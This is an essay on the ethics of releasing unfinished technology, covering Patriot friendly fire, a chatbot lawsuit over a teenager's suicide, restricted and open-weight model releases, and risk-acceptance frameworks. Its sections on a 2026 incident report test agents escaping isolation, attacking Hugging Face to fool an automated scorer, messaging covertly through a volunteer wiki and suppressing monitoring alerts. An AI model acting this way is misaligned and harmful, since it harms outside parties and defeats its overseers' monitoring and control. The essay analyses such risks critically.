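People share a risk when the same failure would hurt all of them. An engineer who rides in the prototype shares its risk with the pilot. A software company whose product might kill a customer risks lawsuits and lost sales, which is a different and usually much smaller loss.

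A person accepts a risk when they understand it and agree to it with a real chance to say no. A developer can transfer a risk to someone who accepts it, as when a manufacturer warns a test pilot that an engine may fail and pays the pilot to fly with it. The pilot's agreement makes the transfer much easier to defend.

Safety engineers speak of "accepting" a risk even when it would fall on someone else. Under MIL-STD-882, the manager who accepts a weapon's remaining risks is rarely the person the weapon would injure.

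### Engineering as an experiment on the public

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (first published in 1983), the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argued that every engineering project is a kind of social experiment. Engineers work with incomplete knowledge, cannot be sure of the outcome, and learn from what happens after the product is in use. Unlike most experimenters, they have no control group, and their subjects seldom know they are taking part.

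Martin and Schinzinger borrowed the idea of informed consent from medical research. For consent to be valid, people have to give it voluntarily, be competent to decide, and have the information a reasonable person would want, in a form they can understand. Engineers often cannot ask everyone individually, so Martin and Schinzinger would accept the consent of a group that represents people with similar interests and similar exposure to the risk, as long as the information has been public.

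The sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer argued in *Society as a Laboratory* (1994) that scientists had won the freedom to make mistakes partly by keeping them inside the laboratory, where a wrong hypothesis hurt nobody else. But researchers can learn how some technologies, such as nuclear power stations, behave only by running them at full scale, and then the mistakes happen in society too. A company can do this kind of research without calling it research, and then it usually escapes the rules that protect research subjects.

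Legislators have picked up the idea. A California bill of 2025 called children's use of companion chatbots without adequate protections "a reckless social experiment on the most vulnerable users", according to *Too Much Chatter* (2025), a note by the law firm Kelley Drye.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected to the analogy with medical consent in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). A patient can veto an operation, but if everyone living near a planned road could veto it, nobody would build roads. Engineers often can't identify everyone a project will affect. Consent also only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they might have wanted to help shape it.

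In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson suggested a different test. Everyone has a claim not to be put at risk by others, and this claim gives way only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each of them also gets to drive. This test is easier on developers than requiring individual consent, because no single person can stop a project. But developers still can't use a large public benefit to justify endangering someone who gets none of it.

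### Four people the defence has to cover

The best defence of testing in use assumes that the people exposed benefit from the system, know it is unfinished, could refuse to be exposed, and are compensated if it harms them. If all four assumptions hold, early release is a fair bargain, but they hold to very different degrees for different people.

| Person | Benefits? | Knows? | Could refuse? | Compensated? |
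|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier ordered to use a weapon | Usually, if it protects the unit | Only what trainers pass on | Not once ordered | Medical care and survivors' benefits, rarely damages |
| Friendly pilot flying near the weapon | Often, if it protects the air base | Rarely in any detail | No | Much the same as the soldier |
| Teenager using a chatbot | Often, with homework or company | Vaguely | In principle | Only if the family wins or settles a claim |
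| Owner of a website that an AI agent attacks | Not directly | No | No | Only if the owner wins or settles a claim |

The soldier's case is less clear than the table suggests. A volunteer accepted danger by enlisting, and an army could not function if each soldier could refuse each weapon. But a volunteer who agrees to face an enemy has not agreed to face every fault that the army knew about and did not fix. Soldiers rely on commanders to decide whether to accept the risk of a known fault, somewhat as Martin and Schinzinger let a representative group consent for others, and commanders can decide properly only if someone has told them about the fault.

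### Patriot and the friendly pilots, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), an independent panel that advises the defence secretary, still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel counted eight successes and a probable ninth, and none of the missiles killed coalition troops or did any damage.

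In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,500 sorties, and at that rate a pilot who flew 30 sorties had about a one in 700 chance of being shot down by one. A commander deciding how far to trust a Patriot that recommends firing needs a different figure, the share of engagements that destroyed friendly aircraft. That was two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18%, which is the figure John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, uses in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

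The pilots probably benefited from having Patriots near their bases. But that benefit came from the Patriot's ability to hit missiles and did not depend on the weaknesses that made it dangerous to aircraft. One of these weaknesses was Mode IV, an electronic system for telling friend from foe. The panel found that Mode IV had "performed very poorly" and was not very surprised, because the same thing had happened in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had ever had the will to fix it.

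Mode IV may not have been the decisive fault in either shooting. The panel warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. It also criticised the largely automatic way of operating, in which crews learned to trust the software, and the poor links between air defence systems.

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets. In Iraq it identified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Engineers' upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and the training had not covered it. Everyone assumed that the crews would catch the errors, but no test had checked whether they could, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide.

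The 2003 shootings mostly confirmed faults that testers already knew about. Fielding a system to learn about it at least produces information in return for the risk, but here the Army learned little. Known faults can reach the field as easily as unknown ones, especially when a manager can blame them on training and promise to deal with them later.

The Army also came close to blaming the people who operated the system. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. A battery still in automatic mode fired, and its missile hit the F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had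 done what the Army had trained them to do.

In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode. A specialist on the investigating team later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". Hawley has an obvious interest in this story, and we do not hear about the warnings that turned out to be wrong. But his account of the earlier tests is consistent with the Defense Science Board's findings on the exercises.

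After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This made pilots safer, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so it moved risk back to the troops on the ground, who were lucky that no more missiles came.

In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Patriot crews and pilots therefore protected and endangered each other, which is fairly close to the mutual arrangement Hansson had in mind. The people who could have repaired Mode IV years earlier faced neither danger.

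The Army learned from the deaths, but slowly. In 2006 it tested new software meant to correct many of the problems, but Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. By 2017 crews were learning to question the system's judgements, but the Army had not made their training much longer.

### The teenager and the chatbot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened, and that the company shortened GPT-4o's safety testing to a week to launch it before a Google product. If these allegations are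 true, OpenAI missed a chance to find the fault before launch and later failed to act on warnings about this user.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been having suicidal thoughts long before he used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. The case had not gone to trial by the end of 2025.

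The company has a serious argument about causation, because the number of deaths among its users proves little. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among so many people in distress, some will die whatever a chatbot tells them, and others may be alive because it sent them to a helpline. But a court can read the actual conversations, which is better evidence than it gets in many cases about a dangerous product.

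OpenAI's appeal to its terms is weaker, at least as a claim about consent. Users agree to use ChatGPT at their "sole risk", but they can consent to a risk only if they know roughly what it is. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. A parent deciding whether a lonely teenager should use ChatGPT would want to know that beforehand.

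A teenager can also refuse, in principle, by closing the app, but one who depends on a chatbot for company will find it hardest to leave when that would help most. Parents could decide instead, but they usually can't see the conversations. The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 give parents a real say if they know about the controls and their child agrees to link accounts.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, met OpenAI's leaders and came away encouraged, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He conceded that perfection was "impossible" but called Adam Raine's death avoidable, and he wanted the company to verify its users' ages. Bonta was distinguishing harm that nobody could have prevented from harm that the developer could have prevented, and the idea of risk transfer depends on that distinction.

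Florida's attorney general went further in 2026 and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and aggressively marketed ChatGPT while hiding serious risks (Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). By November at least eight states had sued the company over harm to users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of paranoia, suicide and violence (Boone 2026, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

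Florida's allegation of concealment matters most for consent. A competent adult who uses a chatbot knowing that it makes mistakes has accepted much of the risk. But if the company hid what it knew, even that adult accepted a smaller risk than the real one.

### When the test itself harms an outsider

Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, was not taking part in the test that harmed it. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so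 that they could fool it. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway.

Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and state that they noted anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. But they looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, though they don't help much in judging whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

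Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, which did not learn of it until about a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

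Hugging Face had by then done much of the cleanup. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists, reported the break-in to the police, and had staff working around the clock. It also advised its users to change their access tokens, which left some of the work to people even further removed from OpenAI's experiment.

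When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked them, so they had to use an open-weight model instead. The agents that attacked them, by contrast, had been running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to test that way. A model that refuses to attempt a cyberattack provides little evidence of what it could do for someone who got past the refusals, and everyone with a website, including Hugging Face, benefits if a lab finds this out before release. But as with the Patriot, the benefit did not depend on the fault, since OpenAI could have learned what the models could do while keeping them properly contained. A developer who removes one layer of protection for a test also has more reason to check that the containment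 works.

Krohn and Weyer worried about research that can only be done outside the laboratory. OpenAI's evaluation was supposed to stay inside the laboratory but escaped. A pre-deployment evaluation of a capable agent can therefore put outsiders at risk, which complicates the usual advice to test more before release.

Unlike Hugging Face, which had a security team, the German programming wiki DseWiki is run by volunteers. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents working on another set of tasks made more than 15,000 edits to it and used it to swap messages. A moderator started deleting the pages as spam on 2 June, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that nobody noticed until late August, but that is true only of the connection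 with OpenAI, which outside researchers uncovered. At ten seconds per edit, a volunteer would need about 42 hours to check 15,000 edits.

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, also found that OpenAI agents had taken unauthorised actions on its platforms, including edits (Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*).

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not secured. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were getting out, and that it has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more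 than 80 times during testing.

Bonta objects to risk transfer, though he doesn't use the term. He argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. He wants a judge to treat OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance and order the company to change the practices he objects to and give up any profits from them.

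OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major lab had identified. The company had published detailed reports since July and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs' difficulties suggest that containment is hard, but they also make an escape easier to foresee. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret because the complaint's introduction does not break it down. An agent that reads a file it should not and an agent that breaks into a company could both count as a loss of control.

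### Whether liability returns the cost

A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a financial reason to prevent any harm that cost less to prevent than to compensate. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a company $10 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm. If the company expects to pay the full $30 million, it will do the testing. If only one victim in five ever recovers anything, the company expects testing to save it only $6 million in damages, so it has a financial reason to release now.

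Many victims will never be compensated. A wiki volunteer is unlikely to hire a lawyer over 42 lost hours, and somebody who took bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect it with getting sicker. The state can sue on behalf of such people, which is a good argument for Bonta's approach. But civil penalties go to the government, so they can change the developer's incentives without compensating the volunteer.

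Public nuisance cases can produce money for repairs. Californian cities and counties brought one against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. That lawsuit had begun in 2000, and if a case about a frontier model took as long, the model may be obsolete before a court decided what harm it had caused.

Soldiers have even less recourse. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that service members cannot sue the federal government for injuries arising from their service. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), it also protected contractors from many claims over design defects, provided that the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. The last condition gives contractors a strong reason to tell the Pentagon about faults,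 but it doesn't require the Pentagon to tell the pilots who fly the aircraft.

Liability can also discourage the observation that testing in use depends on. Bonta supports his case partly with OpenAI's own disclosures, such as its report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Another lab could conclude that it is safer not to look for such incidents, or not to publish them. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents. The company disputes this and says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the law is to reward developers for looking, they must be no better off staying silent than disclosing what they find, which probably requires making the reporting of serious incidents compulsory.

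Compensating people in full for a harm does not mean they agreed to the risk. Hugging Face could recover the cost of every hour its staff worked that week and still object that nobody had asked its permission. When a user dies, any damages go to someone other than the person who bore the risk.

### Delay has victims too

The strongest reply to all this is that people also suffer while a developer waits. If the Army had kept its Patriots at home in 2003 until it had fixed them, nine missiles would have been more likely to hit coalition troops. It is harder to identify the people who would have benefited from a delayed AI model, such as patients whose illnesses it would have caught. They are easy to forget because they can't sue anyone and because officials get far more blame for a harmful release than for a late one.

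Suppose a chatbot that gives medical advice would prevent 300 deaths a year and cause 20. Delaying its release by three months for more testing would allow 75 deaths it would have prevented and avoid five it would have caused, a net increase of 70 deaths. If the testing halved the deaths it causes, from 20 a year to ten, making up for the delay would take seven years. On these figures, the developer should release the chatbot now.

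But a developer can usually release to some people now and others later. Suppose that ten of the 20 people harmed each year are under 18, and that only three of the 300 people saved are. Keeping under-18s out for those three months would prevent two or three deaths and lead to less than one. This doesn't show in the totals because they add up benefits and harms that go to different people, which is what Hansson objected to.

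It also matters who does the sum. In *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), Hélène Hermansson and Hansson distinguish the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit and the people who decide, and ask whether those who decide gain from others' exposure. An AI company that releases early gains revenue and a lead over its rivals, so it has a motive to overestimate the 300 and underestimate the 20. Its estimate may still be right, but the people exposed have good reason to want someone else to check it.

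Avoiding delay is a much weaker excuse for leaving a known fault unfixed in a system already in service. The Army began fielding the Patriot in 1984, and the identification problem came up in one exercise after another. The Army could have worked on that problem for years while the batteries stayed in service, without leaving anyone undefended.

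## When learning in the field is sound engineering

Releasing a system too early or too late can lead to deaths, so a developer must decide which faults to look for before release and which to leave for users to find. Scholars of technology studied this choice for cars and nuclear reactors long before the first chatbot. Their theories of trial and error suggest seven conditions for learning from use. Some military and AI releases meet most of these conditions, and others fall far short of them.

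### Hard to foresee early, hard to change late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still change a technology while it is young, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He thought that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

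Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Today everybody knows about the pollution, but too much else depends on the car to change it quickly.

A hosted AI model can still face the dilemma, even though its developer can withdraw it within a day. Other companies build products on the model, and their customers come to rely on those products. After a year, withdrawing the model may be technically easy but so disruptive that the developer keeps putting it off.

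Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and undo its effects, both at little expense. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, and warned against long lead times, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. An interceptor in an Alaskan silo has all the features he warned about, while a drone radio that soldiers can reprogram has almost none of them.

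Being able to correct mistakes costs money, however. Croy (1996) objects in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without predicting how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If they turn out to be trivial, the money was wasted. This is a good objection to relying on flexibility alone, but the prediction can be rough. A developer who can't list all of a system's effects can still ask what the worst plausible failure would be and whether anyone could recover from it.

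### Wildavsky's case for small errors

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people had become too afraid of mistakes. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* after that year's accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he attacked the demand that nobody try a new technology without a guarantee against error. He argued that someone who has to know how everything will turn out can't do anything new. The steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because engineers learn from what went wrong.

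Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harms, with resilience, which means being able to recover from them. According to Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred resilience unless people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Otherwise they might spend heavily on preventing the wrong danger and have less left for the one that occurred. OpenAI's early focus on political disinformation from GPT-3 fits this pattern.

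Wildavsky wrote that people should "sample the unknown in small doses" rather than try everything at full scale. In his 1979 letter, he also accepted that society should guard against the most likely and most dangerous evils, and that relying on resilience alone would overwhelm people's capacity to respond.

Trial and error also requires that someone survive each error to try again. If each of 100 trials has a 1% chance of destroying the society that runs it, the society has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving them all, however much it learns from the successful ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) apply this point to AI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, but a global or irreversible disaster, such as one from an AI-enabled biological weapon, might leave no opportunity to learn.

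Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who received which. Wildavsky assumed, too, that companies' short-term interests would lead them to the kind of trial and error that improves safety, but Short noted that research had seldom confirmed this. A company may learn from an error that costs it money and ignore one that harms only its neighbours. Many hazards are also discovered only because scientists look for them, which requires funding, often from the government.

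### Two countries with the same failure rate

Wildavsky relied on redundancy, such as backup parts and competing suppliers, to keep small errors from growing. He noted that redundancy works only if a part and its backup fail independently.

Imagine two countries that each have 10,000 hospital drug pumps. In both, the average pump fails on one day in 10,000. In the first country the pumps fail independently, so about one fails each day. In the second they all run the same software and fail together, about once in 27 years.

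In the first country, a hospital that uses 50 pumps and keeps two spares will have three or more fail on the same day about once in 50 million days. Nurses replace the broken pumps, and engineers get about 30 failures a month to study from across the country. If they find a common cause after 100 failures, they can prevent thousands more.

In the second country, ten thousand pumps stop on the same day, and the spares fail too. The engineers have had no earlier failures to learn from.

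Until that day, the second country's record looks better. It has a 96% chance of getting through its first year without a failure. An official who treated every pump on every day as a separate trial would count 3.65 million clean trials and conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate is below about one in 1.2 million. The true rate is about 120 times that. Because the pumps fail together, the official has only 365 trials, one for each day, and can rule out only rates above about one in 120.

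Starting with 100 pumps would limit the damage in the second country, but it would not reveal the fault any sooner. Buying half the pumps from a company with different software would give hospitals a backup, but it would also cost more, as Collingridge expected flexibility to.

Frontier models can fail in both ways. When a chatbot invents a reference in one conversation, most other users are unaffected. But if someone publishes a prompt that gets around its safeguards, the prompt may work on every copy at once. The Patriot's clock error was also in every battery, but each battery lost its targets only after it had itself been running for a long time, so Israeli crews could discover the fault in time to warn the Americans.

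### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) turned ideas like these into a checklist. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. After more than fifty years of use, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste safely for up to 10,000 years still is. By the same reasoning, a company may know a lot about how a model answers short questions and very little about how it behaves when working alone for a week.

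Van de Poel took the requirements for medical research in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US rules on human subjects, and sorted them under four principles of medical ethics. He then adapted them to technologies whose risks may be unknown and may fall on whole communities.

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions, in brief |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks as far as reasonably possible; deliberate scaling up; flexibility without lock-in; no damage to resilience |
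| Do good | A reasonable expectation of social benefits; clear responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respect autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; subjects' influence over the experiment; their freedom to withdraw |
| Be just | Exclusion of vulnerable people, extra protection or particular benefits for them; fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversal of harm or, if that is impossible, compensation |

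Van de Poel took the idea of deliberate scaling up from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted societies to reform themselves piece by piece. He took flexibility from Collingridge and resilience from Wildavsky. He left out the medical requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because nobody can compare the two for a technology whose risks are unknown. He also replaced individual consent with collective approval, and added protections to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for its own benefit.

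The list covers more than engineering, and few frontier models would meet its requirement of democratic approval. It also requires willingness to stop, but it omits two things that matter a great deal for AI companies: what would make a company willing to stop, and how fast a fault can be corrected compared with how fast it spreads. That comparison is essential for software that can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day.

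### Seven conditions and some hard cases

Trial and error works if the error teaches something that people could not have learned more cheaply, if they survive it, and if the lesson arrives before too many others suffer the same harm. An inventor who tests a ladder by climbing it pays for the lesson personally. A developer who tests on the public usually doesn't, so the people exposed need some protection as well. This gives seven conditions:

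1. The developer has already run every test likely to cost less than the harm it would prevent.
2. People could recover from the worst credible failure, and the developer could withdraw the system.
3. Few people are exposed at first, and the developer exposes more only after seeing evidence that could have stopped the expansion.
4. Someone records failures and recognises them, without relying on the victims to complain.
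5. The developer can correct a fault before it spreads beyond the harm that the plan allowed for.
6. A named person has the authority to stop the release and an incentive to use it.
7. The people exposed have agreed to the risk, or someone has protected them from it.

Each condition needs some care, because a strict reading can forbid too much and a loose one can allow almost anything.

A developer can always think of one more test, so a developer applying the rule about cheap tests has to include the cost of waiting. Suppose a month of testing would cost $1 million, including what users lose by the delay, and has a 5% chance of finding a particular fault. If the fault would do $10 million of harm, the test prevents $500,000 of harm on average and isn't worth running. If the fault would do $100 million of harm, the test prevents $5 million on average and is worth running. The Patriot's software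 did not get a long test run before Dhahran, and on any reasonable estimate one would have been worthwhile.

The word "credible" keeps people from blocking a technology by citing any disaster they can imagine. Van de Poel's example is "grey goo", tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with the scenario, has conceded that it is unlikely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserve more attention. A failure is credible if someone can describe how it would happen and the evidence doesn't rule out any of the steps. Claude Mythos Preview's success at exploiting weaknesses in real software made a serious cyberattack credible before anybody had used the model for one.

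Death is irreversible, so a rule that allowed only reversible harm would forbid every new medicine. Regulators license drugs that will harm a few patients, but they first require trials that limit how common the harm can be. Doctors then watch for rarer side effects. A developer can likewise release a system that might occasionally contribute to a death, if tests have already shown that this is rare enough to accept. But the developer can't use deaths among users to find out how dangerous the system is.

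A small first deployment can also miss problems that appear only when many systems operate together. Ten drones on the same radio channel form 45 pairs that might interfere, while 1,000 drones form 499,500. A flawless trial of ten is weak evidence about the larger fleet, so the army should also try 50 and then 200. Before each step, it needs to decide what result would make it stop. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update gave no protection because the company took users' approval as a reason to proceed.

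Even a developer that records everything needs people with the time and expertise to look for failures, including those that users like. A hospital whose machines log 10,000 alarms a day may still overlook the one that matters. Privacy limits how much a developer should record, particularly when people discuss their health, but the developer can ask for volunteers or keep records for only a short time.

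A developer has to correct faults faster than the software spreads. Suppose an app starts with 1,000 users and doubles that number every week. If the developer finds and fixes a harmful fault within three weeks, the fault reaches at most 8,000 people. If the harm takes 13 weeks to become visible, the fault reaches more than 8 million, even if the repair takes only a minute. The developer should either find a faster way to detect such harm or wait 13 weeks before letting the number of users grow.

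A manager whose bonus depends on the launch is unlikely to use the authority to stop it. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria from other dangerous industries, and the median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who could veto a release. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let them all lower their standards together.

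These scores measure promises, and a company can behave better than its documents require, as OpenAI did when it paused some training in 2026. The law may also discourage firm promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and the easiest way for a developer to avoid the fine is to promise nothing specific. The fine is also small compared with the revenue from a successful model.

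A passenger in an experimental self-driving car may have agreed to the risk, but pedestrians have not. The developer can protect them by testing on a closed track first, then driving slowly with a trained person ready to brake. If a collision still happens, insurance pays for some of the harm.

A developer can partly make up for a weakness under one condition by doing better on another. For instance, slow repairs matter less when ten people use the system than when a million do. But no amount of monitoring can make up for a failure that nobody can recover from.

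### Restricted access to models that can hack

Models that are very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software were a difficult case for the conditions in 2026. Both defenders repairing their systems and criminals attacking them want these models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews how developers should decide on such releases. Standard practice in other industries is to assess the risk, add safeguards and reassess it. If the risk is still too high, the developer adds more safeguards, halts the release or recalls the product. A developer can also choose an option between public release and secrecy, such as hosting the model on its own servers, admitting only approved users or releasing it gradually.

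Anthropic combined these options by offering its Mythos models to selected partners and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 to the public. Under such a scheme, the developer checks who a customer is before providing abilities it withholds from everyone else.

Restricted access does well on several conditions. The developer starts with few users, knows who they are and can cut them off. A small group also gives criminals fewer ways in. If each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 accounts will do so in a year is about 5%. With 5,000 accounts, the chance is over 99%. A restricted scheme can therefore lose most of its protection as it grows, even if the developer vets every customer equally carefully.

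However, restricted access is a poor way to learn about misuse. A bank's security team has no reason to try what a criminal would try, so months of good behaviour by partners are weak evidence of how the public would use the same model. Partners can show Anthropic what the model can do, and therefore which requests a public version should refuse, but the company has to hire people to attack those refusals to find out whether they work. Fable 5's public release was therefore a new trial, with new safeguards and more users, and needed its own evidence.

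People outside the scheme also remain exposed. An approved user could attack the network of a hospital that never agreed to the risk, and the developer may see the attack only in its logs. The strongest argument for accepting this risk is that defenders get time to repair weaknesses before other developers' models can exploit them. This benefits the hospital only if the partners report the weaknesses and somebody installs the repairs.

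Companies often make these decisions with less justification than other industries require. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers generally judge whether a risk is acceptable by what a model can do, and often leave no safety margin for errors in their tests. In American aviation, the regulator, rather than each manufacturer, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. Some AI developers have begun writing safety cases, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that these cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

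Companies often use their most advanced models internally first, but much less is known about how they decide to do so. Internal use is the smallest deployment a company can start with, and OpenAI learned a lot from using its long-running model this way. But if a model can reach the internet, people outside the company may be exposed to it before the company decides whether to release it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

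A developer who publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can no longer withdraw it. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article about biofuels, points out that the word "experiment" suggests that someone can cancel or adjust the activity, or that people can withdraw. By this standard, publishing weights ends the experiment. The developer can still learn from what happens and build a safer successor, but it can't correct the copies people already have.

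The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it first offered the model through its own apps and API in October 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 4 November.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before publishing the weights. This was a sensible safeguard because a filter on Moonshot's servers does nothing for a copy on someone else's computer, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the model out of refusing. Removing the material at least keeps the knowledge out of every copy. Engineers have preferred to design hazards out since the early missile programmes, and Ziosi and colleagues place changes to training data at the same level. They cite early evidence that developers can reliably keep complex scientific and technical knowledge out of models, although the method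 works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, thought it unusual for a company to describe in a launch post how it had measured and reduced a model's ability to write working exploits. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the reduction lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power can also try to train the missing skill back in. The most informative test before release would be for Moonshot to try this itself and report how much it cost.

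The 12 days between launch and the promised date for the weights could have served as a trial, because Moonshot could watch how people used the hosted model and cancel the release of the weights if something went wrong. But it had already announced the date, and 12 days is too short to notice harm that builds up slowly. Maier noted that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were out, when it would be too late for a bad result to stop the release.

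Open weights have advantages that Collingridge and Wildavsky would have recognised. Users don't depend on one company's servers, and they can refuse updates they dislike and examine the model for faults. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its systems. These benefits make society more resilient, but copies of a model share the same faults, and no one can repair every copy.

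Publishing a model's weights can be reasonable when the worst credible misuse is mild, as it turned out to be with GPT-2. For a model that scores 81% on a hacking test, the developer has to determine whether it is safe before publishing the weights, because lessons learned afterwards can improve only the next model.

### The conditions applied

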